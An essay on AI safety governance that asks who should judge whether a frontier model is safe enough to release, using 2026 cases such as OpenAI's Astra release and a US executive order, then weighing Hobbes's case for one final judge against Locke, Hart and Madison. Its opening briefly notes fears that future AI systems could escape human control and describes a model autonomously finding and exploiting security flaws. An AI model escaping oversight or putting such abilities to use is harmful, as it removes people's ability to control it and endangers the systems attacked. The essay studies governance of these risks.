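# Who should decide how safe a deployed AI system must be: one authority or many

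## What has to be decided before an AI system counts as safe enough

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train general-purpose AI models that write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The most capable, called frontier models, could also help someone break into computer networks or acquire a biological weapon, and some researchers fear that later systems could escape human control. Before such a model reaches the public, someone has to judge whether it is safe enough. Experts disagree about how large the dangers are, and people also disagree about whose judgement should be binding. The main candidates are a single authority with the final say, the developer, and a process shared by auditors, several governments and the public. To compare them, we first need to know what the judgement involves.

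OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is a useful case. On 7 August the company said that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities. It would expand testing, pause internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, and slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September the company had more evidence, and it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did reach the Critical level. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could, without human direction, find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to use them to break into a wide range of well-defended systems. Two days later OpenAI released the model with protections that its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened.

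Five questions needed an answer on the way to that release:

1. How large is the risk?
2. How much risk is acceptable?
3. Which safeguards bring the risk down to that level?
4. Who checks the answers to the first three questions?
5. Who can stop the release?

OpenAI made the assessment, wrote the rules, chose the safeguards and announced the launch. In a post about Astra's cyber capabilities, it also committed to working with governments, safety institutes and civil society, but this commitment gave none of them a veto.

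### A question of fact and a question of value

The size of a risk is mainly a question of fact. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines the level of risk as the combined measure of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. A risk estimate is a claim about those two quantities, and it is right or wrong even if nobody can yet tell which. One of the paper's examples is a claim that deploying a certain system raises by 0.01% the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon by following the system's instructions.

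A risk threshold is the level of estimated risk above which a developer may not build or release a system. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. This figure reflects how much danger a society will accept for the sake of air travel. No measurement could show that it is correct, so the second question is mainly one of value.

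Koessler and colleagues divide the question of value into three trade-offs, all of which Astra raised. The first is how to weigh harms against benefits. A model that finds security flaws helps both attackers and the people who repair the flaws, and OpenAI argued that defenders should have such models so they can find weaknesses first. The second is how much weight to give the burden of safeguards. OpenAI limited access to Astra's most powerful cyber functions and warned that its safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse; Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that this could slow or stop users' tasks, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. The third concerns uncertainty. In August OpenAI had no proof that Astra was dangerous at the Critical level but could not rule it out, and it treated that as reason enough to slow down, whereas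 a company that required proof could have continued despite the same test results.

"Necessary safety" combines a factual estimate with a value judgment. The estimate is R, the risk that remains with a given set of safeguards, and the judgment is T, the highest acceptable risk. The system is safe enough when R ≤ T and needs more safety when R > T. Two people can therefore disagree about whether a model needs another safeguard because they estimate R differently, and better tests could in principle resolve that disagreement. They can also agree on R but disagree on T, perhaps because one runs a hospital's computer network and the other sells software that the model would improve, and no test would resolve that disagreement.

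The separation is imperfect because anyone who estimates R must first choose which harms to count and in what units, and those choices involve values. Legislation can also mix estimation with value judgments. For systems that the European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes as high-risk, Article 9(5) requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable" but gives no figure.

Estimates of R are also still highly unreliable, as Koessler and colleagues stress, so developers mostly rely on capability thresholds instead. These are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop, such as OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity. Ability is easier to test than risk, but risk also depends on how many attackers there are, what else they can do, whether they want to use the model, and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies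 setting these thresholds seemed to consider mostly whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, and much less how likely the harm was. A capability threshold that appears purely technical can therefore include an unstated choice of T. They recommend that companies first define risk thresholds, trace the paths that lead from a model's abilities to harm, use those to help set the capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

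A developer usually collects such thresholds in a safety framework, its published rules for testing models and deciding whether to release them. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the High capability threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". At the Critical threshold, the risks must also be sufficiently minimized during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. The word "sufficiently" brings in T, and someone has to decide what it means in each case. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, recommends the level and type of safeguards.

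### Checking, stopping and the right to decide

The fourth and fifth questions need separate answers because, in AI, the power to inspect a system and the power to block its release often belong to different bodies, whereas in familiar industries the inspector can often also refuse a permit. Pre-release review means that an outside body, usually a government, examines a model before the public can use it. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directed officials to design a voluntary framework for such review. Under the framework, developers could give the federal government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) rules out reading those provisions as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance, so the order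 lets the government examine a model if the developer agrees but gives it no power to block the release.

Later that month the administration went beyond the text and asked OpenAI to stagger the release of another model, GPT-5.6, over security concerns, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report in *The Information* cited by McNeal (2026) in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. If the remark is accurate, officials were exercising something close to a licensing power over a product that no licensing law covered. Any account of who can stop a release has to include this sort of pressure, even though it is harder to see and to appeal against than a statute.

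A safety check is also only as reliable as the body that makes it. The US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. In November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, the Associated Press (AP) reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Two former officials told the AP that CAISSI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that politics would influence its findings, while others expected the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money.

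Developers can pause their own work. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next one from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that he called for mandatory testing by government agencies or third parties. Until such testing exists, Anthropic judges its own progress. Amodei said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied" by January, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

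Whether Anthropic should be the one that has to be satisfied is a question of legitimacy, meaning the right to decide for others. Legitimacy is different from the skill to decide well and the power to enforce a decision. OpenAI's engineers probably knew more about Astra than anyone else, and the company was able to withhold it, but neither fact gives OpenAI the right to set the level of danger for a water utility that has never bought its products.

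Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define risk thresholds, though they encourage companies to start experimenting with thresholds of their own. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, is more skeptical of both. Writing in May, after Anthropic had withheld its model Mythos because of cybersecurity risks, she objected that the public was relying on the discretion of a few executives. A cautious decision does not answer her objection, because it concerns who decides. She thought a federal review would be no better if intelligence officials staffed it and the industry influenced it directly. In her view, holding public office is not enough to make a reviewer legitimate; the reviewer must also be independent of the companies under review.

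### The number of judges and the last word

The number of bodies that judge whether an AI system is safe enough is a separate matter from whether any of them is a final judge, meaning a person or body whose decision ends a dispute because no further appeal exists. People often combine the two when they describe the choice as one between a single judge and many. A procedure with many judges may still give one of them the final decision, and a single judge may not have that power.

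All four combinations exist in AI. AFP reported in *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) that Google decided in September 2026 to withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being. Google made that judgement alone, and it took effect. Under the June executive order, the federal government can act as the sole outside reviewer, but the developer still decides. In another procedure under the same order, several officials advise and one decides. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines the level of cyber ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", but must first consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency.

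In the remaining combination, several bodies judge safety and none has final authority, as with the US federal government and the states. The states pass their own AI laws, and the administration has tried for a year to override them. It has mainly used an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

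| | One body has the last word | No judge in the procedure has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| **One judge** | Google withholds Gemini 4 Argon from the public (AFP) | The federal government reviews a model before release and cannot block it under the June order (White House) |
| **Several judges** | The NSA Director sets the threshold for "covered" models after consulting other officials (White House) | States pass AI laws, and the administration contests them without a statute that overrides them (Broadband Breakfast) |

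From here on, a single authority means one person or body that makes the final decision on how much safety is required. The body may be an assembly with hundreds of members, and it may take outside advice. A developer that hires ten outside auditors but makes the final decision itself is still a single authority. In a plural process, several independent bodies or groups share the decision, and none can make it alone.

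The lack of a final authority can be temporary. Congress could settle much of the dispute over state laws through pre-emption, in which a national law displaces state laws on the same matter. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would originally have barred states from placing new duties on developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Its Democratic co-author now wants floor pre-emption, which lets stricter state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Someone would still have to decide which state laws count as stricter.

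### Who answers the five questions at the end of 2026

In the United States, developers estimate the risk, set the acceptable level and choose the safeguards, largely under their own frameworks, while state laws add duties that vary by state. CAISSI, through voluntary agreements, and outside auditors do the checking. The companies that signed a White House accord on AI safety in September agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The developer normally decides whether to release a system, subject to any pressure from the administration. As Vellante (2026) points out in *The AI control gap*, the accord created no public authority with mandatory access and penalties. In the European Union, the AI Act also leaves the first estimate and the choice of safeguards to the developer, but makes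 both compulsory. According to Koessler and colleagues, providers of general-purpose models that took more than 10^25 computing operations to train must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act sets no numerical level of acceptable risk, but requires measures in proportion to the risk's severity and probability. Articles 92 and 93 of the Act as adopted in 2024 allow the European Commission to evaluate such a model itself and to request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall it.

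The American answers may change in 2027. Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November, and Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists the leading proposals. Federal safety standards would take part of the second question away from developers, and continuous independent evaluation would make an answer to the fourth compulsory. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Leadership Now Project, a business group, also wants to address the fifth by giving the government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. In early December, lawmakers had reached no consensus on which of these ideas to enact or whether federal rules should displace state rules.

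## Hobbes's argument for one final judge

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679), who lived through the civil war between king and Parliament, made the classic case for giving one body the final say on safety. He published it in Latin in *De Cive* (1642) and again in *Leviathan* (1651). The 1651 English version of *De Cive* is in volume 2 of *The English Works of Thomas Hobbes of Malmesbury*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy*, he sought rational principles for building a state that would not collapse from within. He concluded that a state, or "commonwealth", needs a sovereign, a person or assembly with undivided and unlimited power who is the final judge of what the common safety requires.

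The alternative he feared was private judgement, in which each party decides for itself what its safety requires. His reasoning against it is spread over several chapters of both books and has five main steps:

1. People judge their own dangers differently.
2. No neutral reason is available to settle their disagreements.
3. As long as each person acts on private judgement, everyone is unsafe.
4. One judgement must therefore count as the judgement of all.
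5. Whoever has the duty to protect people must also judge the means of protecting them.

### Why people disagree about danger

In chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes writes that each person has a natural liberty to do whatever "in his own judgement and reason" best preserves his life. People reach different conclusions about what will do so. In *De Cive* 6.9, he traces all controversies to differing opinions about what belongs to whom and about what is just, profitable or good.

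Hobbes also thinks people predictably overrate the present costs of safety and underrate remote dangers. At the end of chapter 18 of *Leviathan*, he compares passion and self-love to "multiplying glasses", which make every small payment towards the common defence look like a great grievance. People lack the "prospective glasses", or telescopes, that would show them the distant miseries such payments prevent.

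This is a plausible account of disagreement, but it gives no reason to expect better judgement from a sovereign. Hobbes says that all men have the multiplying glasses by nature, and a sovereign is a man or a group of men. His case for a single authority therefore has to rest on something other than the quality of the sovereign's judgement.

### Why reason does not end the dispute

In chapter 5 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes compares reasoning to doing accounts. Arithmetic itself is never wrong, but even an expert can add up badly, and a total does not become correct because many people have approved it. When two parties disagree about an account, each believes that reason is on his side, and there is no natural standard of right reason to which both could appeal. Hobbes concludes that they must choose an arbitrator "to whose sentence they will both stand" and treat his reason as right reason. Otherwise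 they will come to blows or leave the matter undecided.

Hobbes adds that people who demand "right reason" as the judge usually mean their own reason. He likens them to a card player who, after the trump suit is set, insists on using as trumps whichever suit he holds most of.

The arbitrator's authority comes from the parties' agreement to abide by his decision. His ruling ends the dispute even if he gets the sum wrong. Hobbes therefore needs to claim only that the parties cannot agree on who has found the truth about a danger. He can accept that this truth exists and that the judge may miss it.

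Hobbes knew that even this claim has exceptions. In the same chapter he says that people reason alike, and well, when they start from good principles, and he asks who would be so stupid as to persist in a mistake in geometry after someone else had pointed it out. In the dedication of *De Cive* he goes further and says that mankind would enjoy lasting peace if moral philosophers had understood human action as well as geometers understand figures. The need for an arbitrator should therefore shrink as knowledge improves. In chapter 30 of *Leviathan*, *Of the Office of the Sovereign Representative*, Hobbes answers that interest interferes, because powerful people reject any doctrine that would restrain them and learned people reject whatever exposes their errors.

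Hobbes also needs to show why disputes about safety have to be settled, since chapter 5 allows a dispute to remain undecided and many can stay that way for centuries without harm. The best reason is that people have to act before they agree. A town that cannot decide whether an army is approaching will still either close its gates or leave them open, and somebody's judgement will prevail either way.

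### Why private judgement makes everyone unsafe

Hobbes calls life without a common authority the condition of nature. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, he argues that people are roughly equal because "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", by stealth or with allies, so nobody is strong enough to ignore the others. In chapter 14 he adds that each person has a right to judge what will help them survive. Since anything might help, this becomes a right to everything, including other people's bodies. While that right lasts, nobody can be secure, however strong or wise.

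In the preface to *De Cive*, Hobbes writes that even if the wicked were fewer than the righteous, people could not tell them apart, so even the most honest person would have to suspect others and strike first. As evidence, he points out that people who live under laws still lock their doors against fellow citizens and their chests against servants.

Some modern readers express this reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party's best choice leaves both worse off. Suppose two neighbours can each disarm or stay armed, and each scores the outcomes as follows:

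| | Neighbour disarms | Neighbour stays armed |
|---|---|---|
| **I disarm** | 3 | 1 |
| **I stay armed** | 4 | 2 |

Staying armed is better for me whatever my neighbour does, since 4 is more than 3 and 2 is more than 1. My neighbour reasons the same way, so we both stay armed and get 2 each, although we could each have had 3. If an authority imposes a penalty of 2 on anyone who stays armed, the bottom row falls to 2 and 0, and disarming becomes the better choice in both columns. Hobbes asks for this kind of penalty in *De Cive* 6.4, where he says that punishments must be great enough that committing an injury is plainly worse for the offender than holding back.

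Scholars still disagree about whether this is the right model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists two other explanations of the conflict: people may be too short-sighted to see their long-term interests, or the passions of a proud and spiteful few may draw everyone else into war. It also notes that families, friendships and shared religion make it unrealistic to treat people as isolated individuals, though small groups may fight for the same reasons individuals do. John Locke, writing a generation later, thought even the condition of nature was better than the arbitrary power of an absolute sovereign.

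The table also shows that the penalty works as long as both neighbours expect to face it, whoever imposes it. Mutual fear is therefore a good reason to have an enforcer, but the argument so far gives no reason for the rest of Hobbes's conclusion, that the enforcer should also make the final decision on every other question of safety.

### Why one judgement must count for everyone

In *De Cive* 5.4 and 5.5 Hobbes argues that human beings need "one will" in the matters necessary for peace and self-defence. In his view, a large group who agree to help one another but keep their own opinions about how to do it may unite for a while in the hope of victory or plunder, but their different views and their envy of one another will later divide them. Bees manage without a government, he says, because a bee's private good is the same as the common good and no bee thinks itself wiser than the rest.

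In chapter 17 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes describes how people create a sovereign by a covenant, or binding agreement. Each person gives up the right of governing himself to one man or assembly, on condition that everyone else does the same. They all submit their wills and judgements to the sovereign's.

The sovereign makes no promise in return. Hobbes argues in chapter 18 that if the sovereign did, some subjects would eventually accuse him of breaking it and others would deny the charge. With no judge between them, the dispute would return "to the sword again". Hobbes therefore applies the reasoning about arbitrators to the sovereign. A condition on the sovereign's power is worthless unless someone can decide whether he has met it, and whoever decides would then be the final judge.

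A subject can submit their judgement to the sovereign and still think a command is mistaken. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Hobbes holds in chapter 42 that when someone obeys outwardly without approving inwardly, the act is the sovereign's and not their own. But Hobbes lets the sovereign decide which doctrines people may teach, because he thinks actions follow from opinions.

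The largest gap in Hobbes's argument is the step from one judge for each dispute to one judge for all disputes. Two merchants who disagree about an account need one arbitrator for that account. They could choose another for a boundary dispute and a third for a debt, and each dispute would still have a final judge. Hobbes gives no reason in chapter 5 to combine these offices. In chapter 18, he argues that the powers of government do not work when they are separated, and the case for a single authority depends heavily on this claim.

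The covenant also requires little consent. The majority chooses the sovereign, and Hobbes says that a dissenter, whether or not anyone asked for his consent, must accept the choice or remain in a state of war with the rest, in which anyone may destroy him without injustice. Hobbes also considers a conqueror's rule as legitimate as an elected government's, provided that the conquered have promised obedience in exchange for their lives. For him, the right to decide for others does not require skill, but it is hard to separate from the power to protect them.

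### Why the protector judges the means

In chapter 18 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that "whosoever has right to the end has right to the means". The end is peace and defence, so the sovereign must therefore judge what serves that end and what hinders it, and may act "beforehand" to prevent a danger as well as afterwards to repair the damage. In *De Cive* 6.8, Hobbes adds a practical reason. If one party had the power to judge and another the power to carry out judgements, "nothing would be done", because a judge who cannot enforce a decision gives it in vain.

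Even if a right to an end includes a right to the necessary means, it does not include a right to decide, without correction, which means are necessary. A shipowner can give a captain the right to buy whatever the voyage requires and still inspect the bills. Hobbes would answer that the captain remains in charge if the inspector can only advise, and that an inspector who can forbid a purchase may leave the ship without a sail in a storm. That risk is serious, but it has to be weighed against the risk that the captain wastes the money, and the principle about ends and means gives no way to compare the two.

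Hobbes expects the sovereign to take advice. In chapter 30 he writes that the best counsellors are those who know most and have least to gain from giving bad advice. He thinks a monarch should hear them separately, since envy and rivalry lead people to contradict one another in an assembly. On domestic matters, he says, the best information comes from the people of each province, who know their own needs. But a sovereign must already know a good deal about an art to recognise who knows its rules. The sovereign who most needs advice is therefore the least able to choose an adviser, and Hobbes offers only rough signs of expertise, such as long practice and consistently good results.

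### What Hobbes means by safety

In chapter 30 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says the sovereign's duty is to secure "the safety of the people". He means more than "a bare preservation" and includes all the other contentments of life that people can obtain by lawful work without endangering the commonwealth. The sovereign must therefore provide equal justice for rich and poor, public support for people who cannot work, and laws that encourage farming, fishing and manufacture. Hobbes takes the same view of safety in chapter 13 of *De Cive*, on the duties of rulers.

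A sovereign can therefore fail by imposing too many rules as well as too few. Hobbes compares good laws to hedges that keep travellers on the road without stopping them. He says a law must be necessary for the people's good and clear about its purpose, and he dismisses unnecessary laws as "traps for money". In *De Cive* 6.3 he says that complete safety from other people is impossible, and that the aim is for people to have no just cause for fear.

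This broad definition makes the comparison with arithmetic less exact. An account has a correct total, but how much comfort to give up for a little more security is mainly a question of value, which calculation cannot settle. This makes an agreed procedure more necessary, but it also gives a wise sovereign less claim to decide alone, since the question is partly about what the subjects want from life. Hobbes still leaves the decision to the sovereign, who must answer for it to God "and to none but Him".

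### A sovereign assembly, and why Hobbes rejects divided power

Hobbes had mild practical reasons for preferring monarchy, but his argument does not require a king. In both books the sovereign can be one man or an assembly, and in *De Cive* 5.7 he treats the will of the majority as the will of the whole council. A sovereign parliament can appoint judges, generals and ministers, because it can overrule them. Hobbes rejects an independent body whose decisions the sovereign cannot overrule.

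Chapter 18 contains his main argument against such a division. A sovereign who gives away command of the army cannot enforce the judgements of his courts, so keeping them is useless. If he gives away the power to raise money, he cannot pay the army. If he gives away control of doctrine, preachers may frighten people into rebellion. He can safely give away some powers, such as coining money, but the essential ones depend on one another. Hobbes took the English Civil War as proof, arguing that it would never have happened if most people had not believed that these powers were divided between the King, the Lords and the Commons.

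In chapter 29 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes blames internal collapse on people as the makers of their states, who build badly because they hold false opinions about government. When he returns to these opinions in chapter 30, he includes the beliefs that sovereign power may be divided and that each person should judge by private conscience what is lawful.

Hobbes gives a more abstract argument against limiting the sovereign, often called the regress argument, in *De Cive* 6.18. Suppose that an authority, A, has limited power. Someone else, B, must have set that limit and must have more power than A. If B's power is also limited, there must be a C above B, and so on until the series reaches an authority with no limit, which is the sovereign. On this view, a constitution meant to limit the highest power only puts that power somewhere else.

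Hobbes makes two arguments about absolute power that are hard to reconcile. In *De Cive* 6.13 he says that every state that has ever existed contained an absolute power, except during civil war. In chapter 30 of *Leviathan* he answers critics who say that no state has ever acknowledged one. He does not name a state that has, but replies that people also lived in flimsy houses until someone learned to build a lasting one. Both statements can be true if states have absolute sovereigns without acknowledging them. But then Hobbes can say that a mixed government that survives has a hidden sovereign and that one that collapses did so because it was divided, so it is hard to see what evidence would count against him.

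Hobbes accepts that his sovereign may abuse power. In a note to *De Cive* 6.13, he argues that "he that hath strength enough to protect all, wants not sufficiency to oppress all". Any power able to protect people is also able to harm them, so a formal limit does not remove the danger. He adds that rulers seldom gain from ruining their subjects, because the subjects' strength is also the rulers' strength, and that even the worst government is barely a hardship compared with civil war.

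### The limits Hobbes allows

Hobbes still sets limits on the subjects' obedience in chapter 21 of *Leviathan*, *Of the Liberty of Subjects*. An agreement not to defend one's own body is void, because nobody can give up the right to defend himself. A subject may therefore refuse to kill or wound himself, to submit to an attacker, or to go without food, air or medicine, even if a court has justly condemned him. He need not confess to a crime unless he has been promised a pardon.

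Hobbes says a subject may refuse other dangerous orders unless his refusal would defeat the purpose for which the sovereign exists. A frightened man may send a capable substitute to war, but he must fight when the defence of the state requires everyone who can bear arms. Subjects are also free to do whatever the law does not regulate, which in practice covers where they live, what they eat, what trade they follow and how they bring up their children. They may even sue the sovereign under an existing law, before judges the sovereign appoints.

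The broadest limit on obedience is that subjects owe it "as long, and no longer, than the power lasteth" by which the sovereign can protect them. A subject whose life is in a conqueror's power may submit to him.

None of these limits creates a body that can overrule the sovereign. The condemned man may resist, but the sovereign may still execute him. *Liberty of Subjects*, a set of course notes from Pomona College, explains that the sovereign has a right to punish and the subject has a right to resist, even though the subject has allowed the sovereign to punish him. Both rights can exist at once because neither party has a duty to give way to the other.

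### Whether self-defence brings private judgement back

Hobbes's contemporary Bishop Bramhall called *Leviathan* a "Rebell's Catechism" because of these exceptions. The American philosopher Jean Hampton developed this worry into an objection in *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986). If subjects keep the right to preserve themselves, someone has to judge when their lives are in danger and whether the sovereign still protects them. Only the subjects can do so, because a sovereign who decided this for them would have taken the right away. They will then obey as long as they privately judge that obedience keeps them safe. Hampton concludes that they have in effect hired an agent they can dismiss, rather than surrendered their right to govern themselves, and that Hobbes's argument for an absolute sovereign therefore fails.

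A defender of Hobbes can reply that this is a right to resist violence against one's own body, which is much narrower than a right to review policy. Chapter 21 forbids anyone to resist the sovereign in defence of another person, guilty or innocent. In *De Cive* 6.5, the power to punish consists in everyone else's promise not to help the person being punished, so a condemned man who resists does so alone and loses. The end of protection is also usually a public event, such as a conquest, which people can recognise without comparing their opinions of the government.

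This reply works for the lone prisoner but less well for groups. Hobbes says that rebels who all expect execution acted unjustly when they first rebelled, but that they may then lawfully fight as an army to defend one another, unless the sovereign offers them a pardon. There are also cases between normal government and conquest. The inhabitants of a besieged city may reasonably disagree about whether their sovereign can still protect them, and a conscript has to judge whether the state really needs him. Hampton is right that Hobbes cannot eliminate private judgement. Hobbes can still argue that peace depends on keeping it to rare and extreme cases, but then the sovereign is a final judge only while most subjects think they are safer under his rule than without it.

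### Whether final rules can replace a final person

*The Concept of Law* (1961), by the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, suggests a different objection. Hart was mainly arguing against John Austin, a nineteenth-century jurist who, like Hobbes, defined law as the command of a sovereign. Hart imagines a king, Rex, whose subjects habitually obey him. When Rex dies, his son can make valid laws on his first day, before anyone has acquired a habit of obeying him. The son's authority must come from a rule that already existed about who succeeds to the office and whom people should therefore obey.

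Hart argues that every developed legal system rests on a rule of recognition, a shared practice among officials of treating certain sources, such as a constitution or acts of a legislature, as law. Such a rule can give a legislature power over some matters and not others. No more powerful body has to order the legislature to stay within this limit, because the legislature never received power over the other matters. In *De Cive* 6.18, Hobbes arrives at a regress by assuming that every limit comes from someone stronger. On Hart's account, the regress can end in a rule that officials accept.

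Hobbes allows the sovereign to be an assembly. Several hundred people can have one will only if they already accept rules about who is a member and whether a majority vote binds the minority. In *De Cive* 6.2, Hobbes makes agreement on majority voting the beginning of the state, so a rule exists before the sovereign does.

The best Hobbesian reply is that someone must decide what a disputed rule means, and whoever has the last word on its meaning seems to be the real sovereign. Hobbes says in chapter 30 that all words are open to ambiguity, and in chapter 18 that covenants are "but words and breath" without force behind them. Hart anticipated this reply with the example of a scorer in a game, whose ruling is final but who is still supposed to apply the scoring rule and can get it wrong. If the scorer ignored the rule altogether, the players would be playing a different game, whose only rule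 was the scorer's discretion. Similarly, a court can end a case without having unlimited power over the law, and other courts or assemblies can have the last word on other matters.

Hart's account depends on officials accepting the same rule, and in England in the 1640s they did not. King and Parliament each claimed control of the army, and no rule they both accepted could settle the dispute. Hobbes's warning is strongest in such cases, but a sovereign also depends on acceptance. Hobbes admits in chapter 30 that neither law nor fear of punishment can maintain the sovereign's rights unless people understand the reasons for them, so he wants the sovereign to have those reasons taught. If teaching and habit can lead a population to accept one person's final authority, Hobbes needs a further reason why they could not lead it to accept a rule that divides final authority among several bodies.

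## Arguments for dividing the authority to judge

John Locke (1632–1704) accepted much of Hobbes's account of the problem but rejected his solution. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1690), he too imagines people without a common authority, each judging and punishing for himself. He grants that this goes badly, because people favour themselves and their friends and punish too harshly when they are angry. In chapter 9 he says that such people lack a settled law, "a known and indifferent judge" (meaning an impartial one) to apply it, and the power to carry out the sentence. Hobbes required the arbitrator's decision to be final, and Locke adds that the judge must not be a party to the dispute.

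### Judging in one's own case

Hobbes and Locke agreed that nobody is fit to judge his own cause. Hobbes exempted the sovereign by treating every subject as the author of whatever the sovereign does, so that a subject who complains can accuse only himself. Locke rejected this exemption because absolute monarchs "are but men" (*Second Treatise*, section 13). He argued that if government exists because people judge badly in their own cases, it makes no sense to let one man judge his own disputes with everybody else.

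In sections 90 and 91 of the Second Treatise, Locke argues that people form a government, and so leave the state of nature, by setting up an authority to which any of them can appeal. A subject who quarrels with an absolute ruler has no such authority to appeal to, so the two are still in the state of nature. The subject is also worse off than before, because he has lost the right to defend himself and the ruler now has an army.

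An absolute ruler may still provide good courts for quarrels among his subjects. In section 93, Locke compares such a ruler to a farmer who stops his working animals from hurting one another because he profits from them. Locke says that people who settle for this guard against polecats and foxes but think it safe to be eaten by lions.

The argument applies more to final judges that have a stake in AI. A ministry with no such stake could judge fairly between a developer and a water company that fears a cyberattack. If the same ministry wanted the developer's model for its own intelligence work, it would be judging partly in its own case. Locke's remedy is to place lawmaking in assemblies whose members must obey the laws they make. He prefers assemblies that dissolve, with members returning to ordinary life, because he expects a permanent assembly, like a monarch, to develop interests of its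 own.

### Who judges the ruler

Someone must still decide whether the rulers have kept within their powers, and Locke gives that decision to the people in section 240 of the *Second Treatise of Government*: "The people shall be judge." He treats rulers as trustees or deputies, and whoever appoints a deputy may judge the deputy's work and dismiss him if he has not done his job. This avoids Hobbes's difficulty about a sovereign who breaks a promise to his subjects, since a trustee can lose his post without having promised anything.

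A follower of Hobbes will reply that this settles nothing. "The people" cannot give a single answer until somebody calls a vote and counts it, and in a crisis both the government and its opponents will claim to speak for them. Locke admits in section 242 that a ruler may refuse to accept the people as umpire. The only recourse is then an "appeal to heaven", which in practice means force, and the injured party must judge for himself when to use it, at the moment when private judgement is most dangerous.

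Locke saw the objection coming and answered it at length in sections 223 to 230. He offers no further judge. He argues instead that leaving this question open is less dangerous than it looks:

- People are slow to abandon their form of government. They put up with great mistakes and bad laws, and rebel only after "a long train of abuses" has made the rulers' intentions plain.
- People who are badly enough treated will rebel whatever doctrine they have learned, even if their rulers claim descent from Jupiter.
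- Rulers who know that they can lose power have a reason not to abuse it, so the people's right to remove them makes rebellion less likely.
- Peace is not worth any price. Ulysses and his men could have had peace in the Cyclops's cave by waiting quietly for him to eat them.

Most of these are claims about how people behave, and Locke's evidence for them is thin. He points out that England, after all its revolutions, returned to king, lords and commons. Hobbes had looked at the same upheavals and concluded that divided authority causes war. Locke leaves the question of whether rulers or subjects have started more of the trouble to "impartial history".

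His answer also depends on timing. Section 220 says that people must be able to act before tyranny is complete, because a remedy that arrives after "their chains are on" is a mockery. Yet he also reassures the reader that people will not act until the abuses are general and visible. Both can be true only if the warning signs appear before tyranny is complete. With a dangerous technology, the first sign that everyone accepts may be the disaster itself, and dismissing the trustee afterwards would help little.

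A further weakness is that voters may not share a standard for judging officials. Chung and Schiff (2025), in *AI and the Social Contract*, observe that Locke assumes a clear and stable definition of natural rights, which people in a diverse society may contest or interpret selectively. Voters who disagree about how much risk is acceptable will also disagree about whether an official betrayed them by accepting a certain risk.

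### Madison's checks between powers

In *The Federalist 51*, a newspaper essay of February 1788 supporting the proposed American constitution, James Madison argues for controls that work every day, before anyone needs to remove a government. (Alexander Hamilton also claimed to have written it, but the internal evidence points to Madison.) Like Hobbes, Madison thinks a government must first be able to control the people it governs, but he adds that it must then control itself. He considers elections the main way to make it do so, but says experience shows that "auxiliary precautions" are also needed.

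Madison wants to give each department of government the means and the motive to resist the others. The members of one department should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of another, and should not control their pay. Each department also needs legal powers to defend itself. The motive is ambition, because an official whose importance depends on the rights of his office will defend those rights when another department encroaches on them. The system can therefore work with selfish officials, which matters because Madison, like Locke, expects rulers to be no better than other people.

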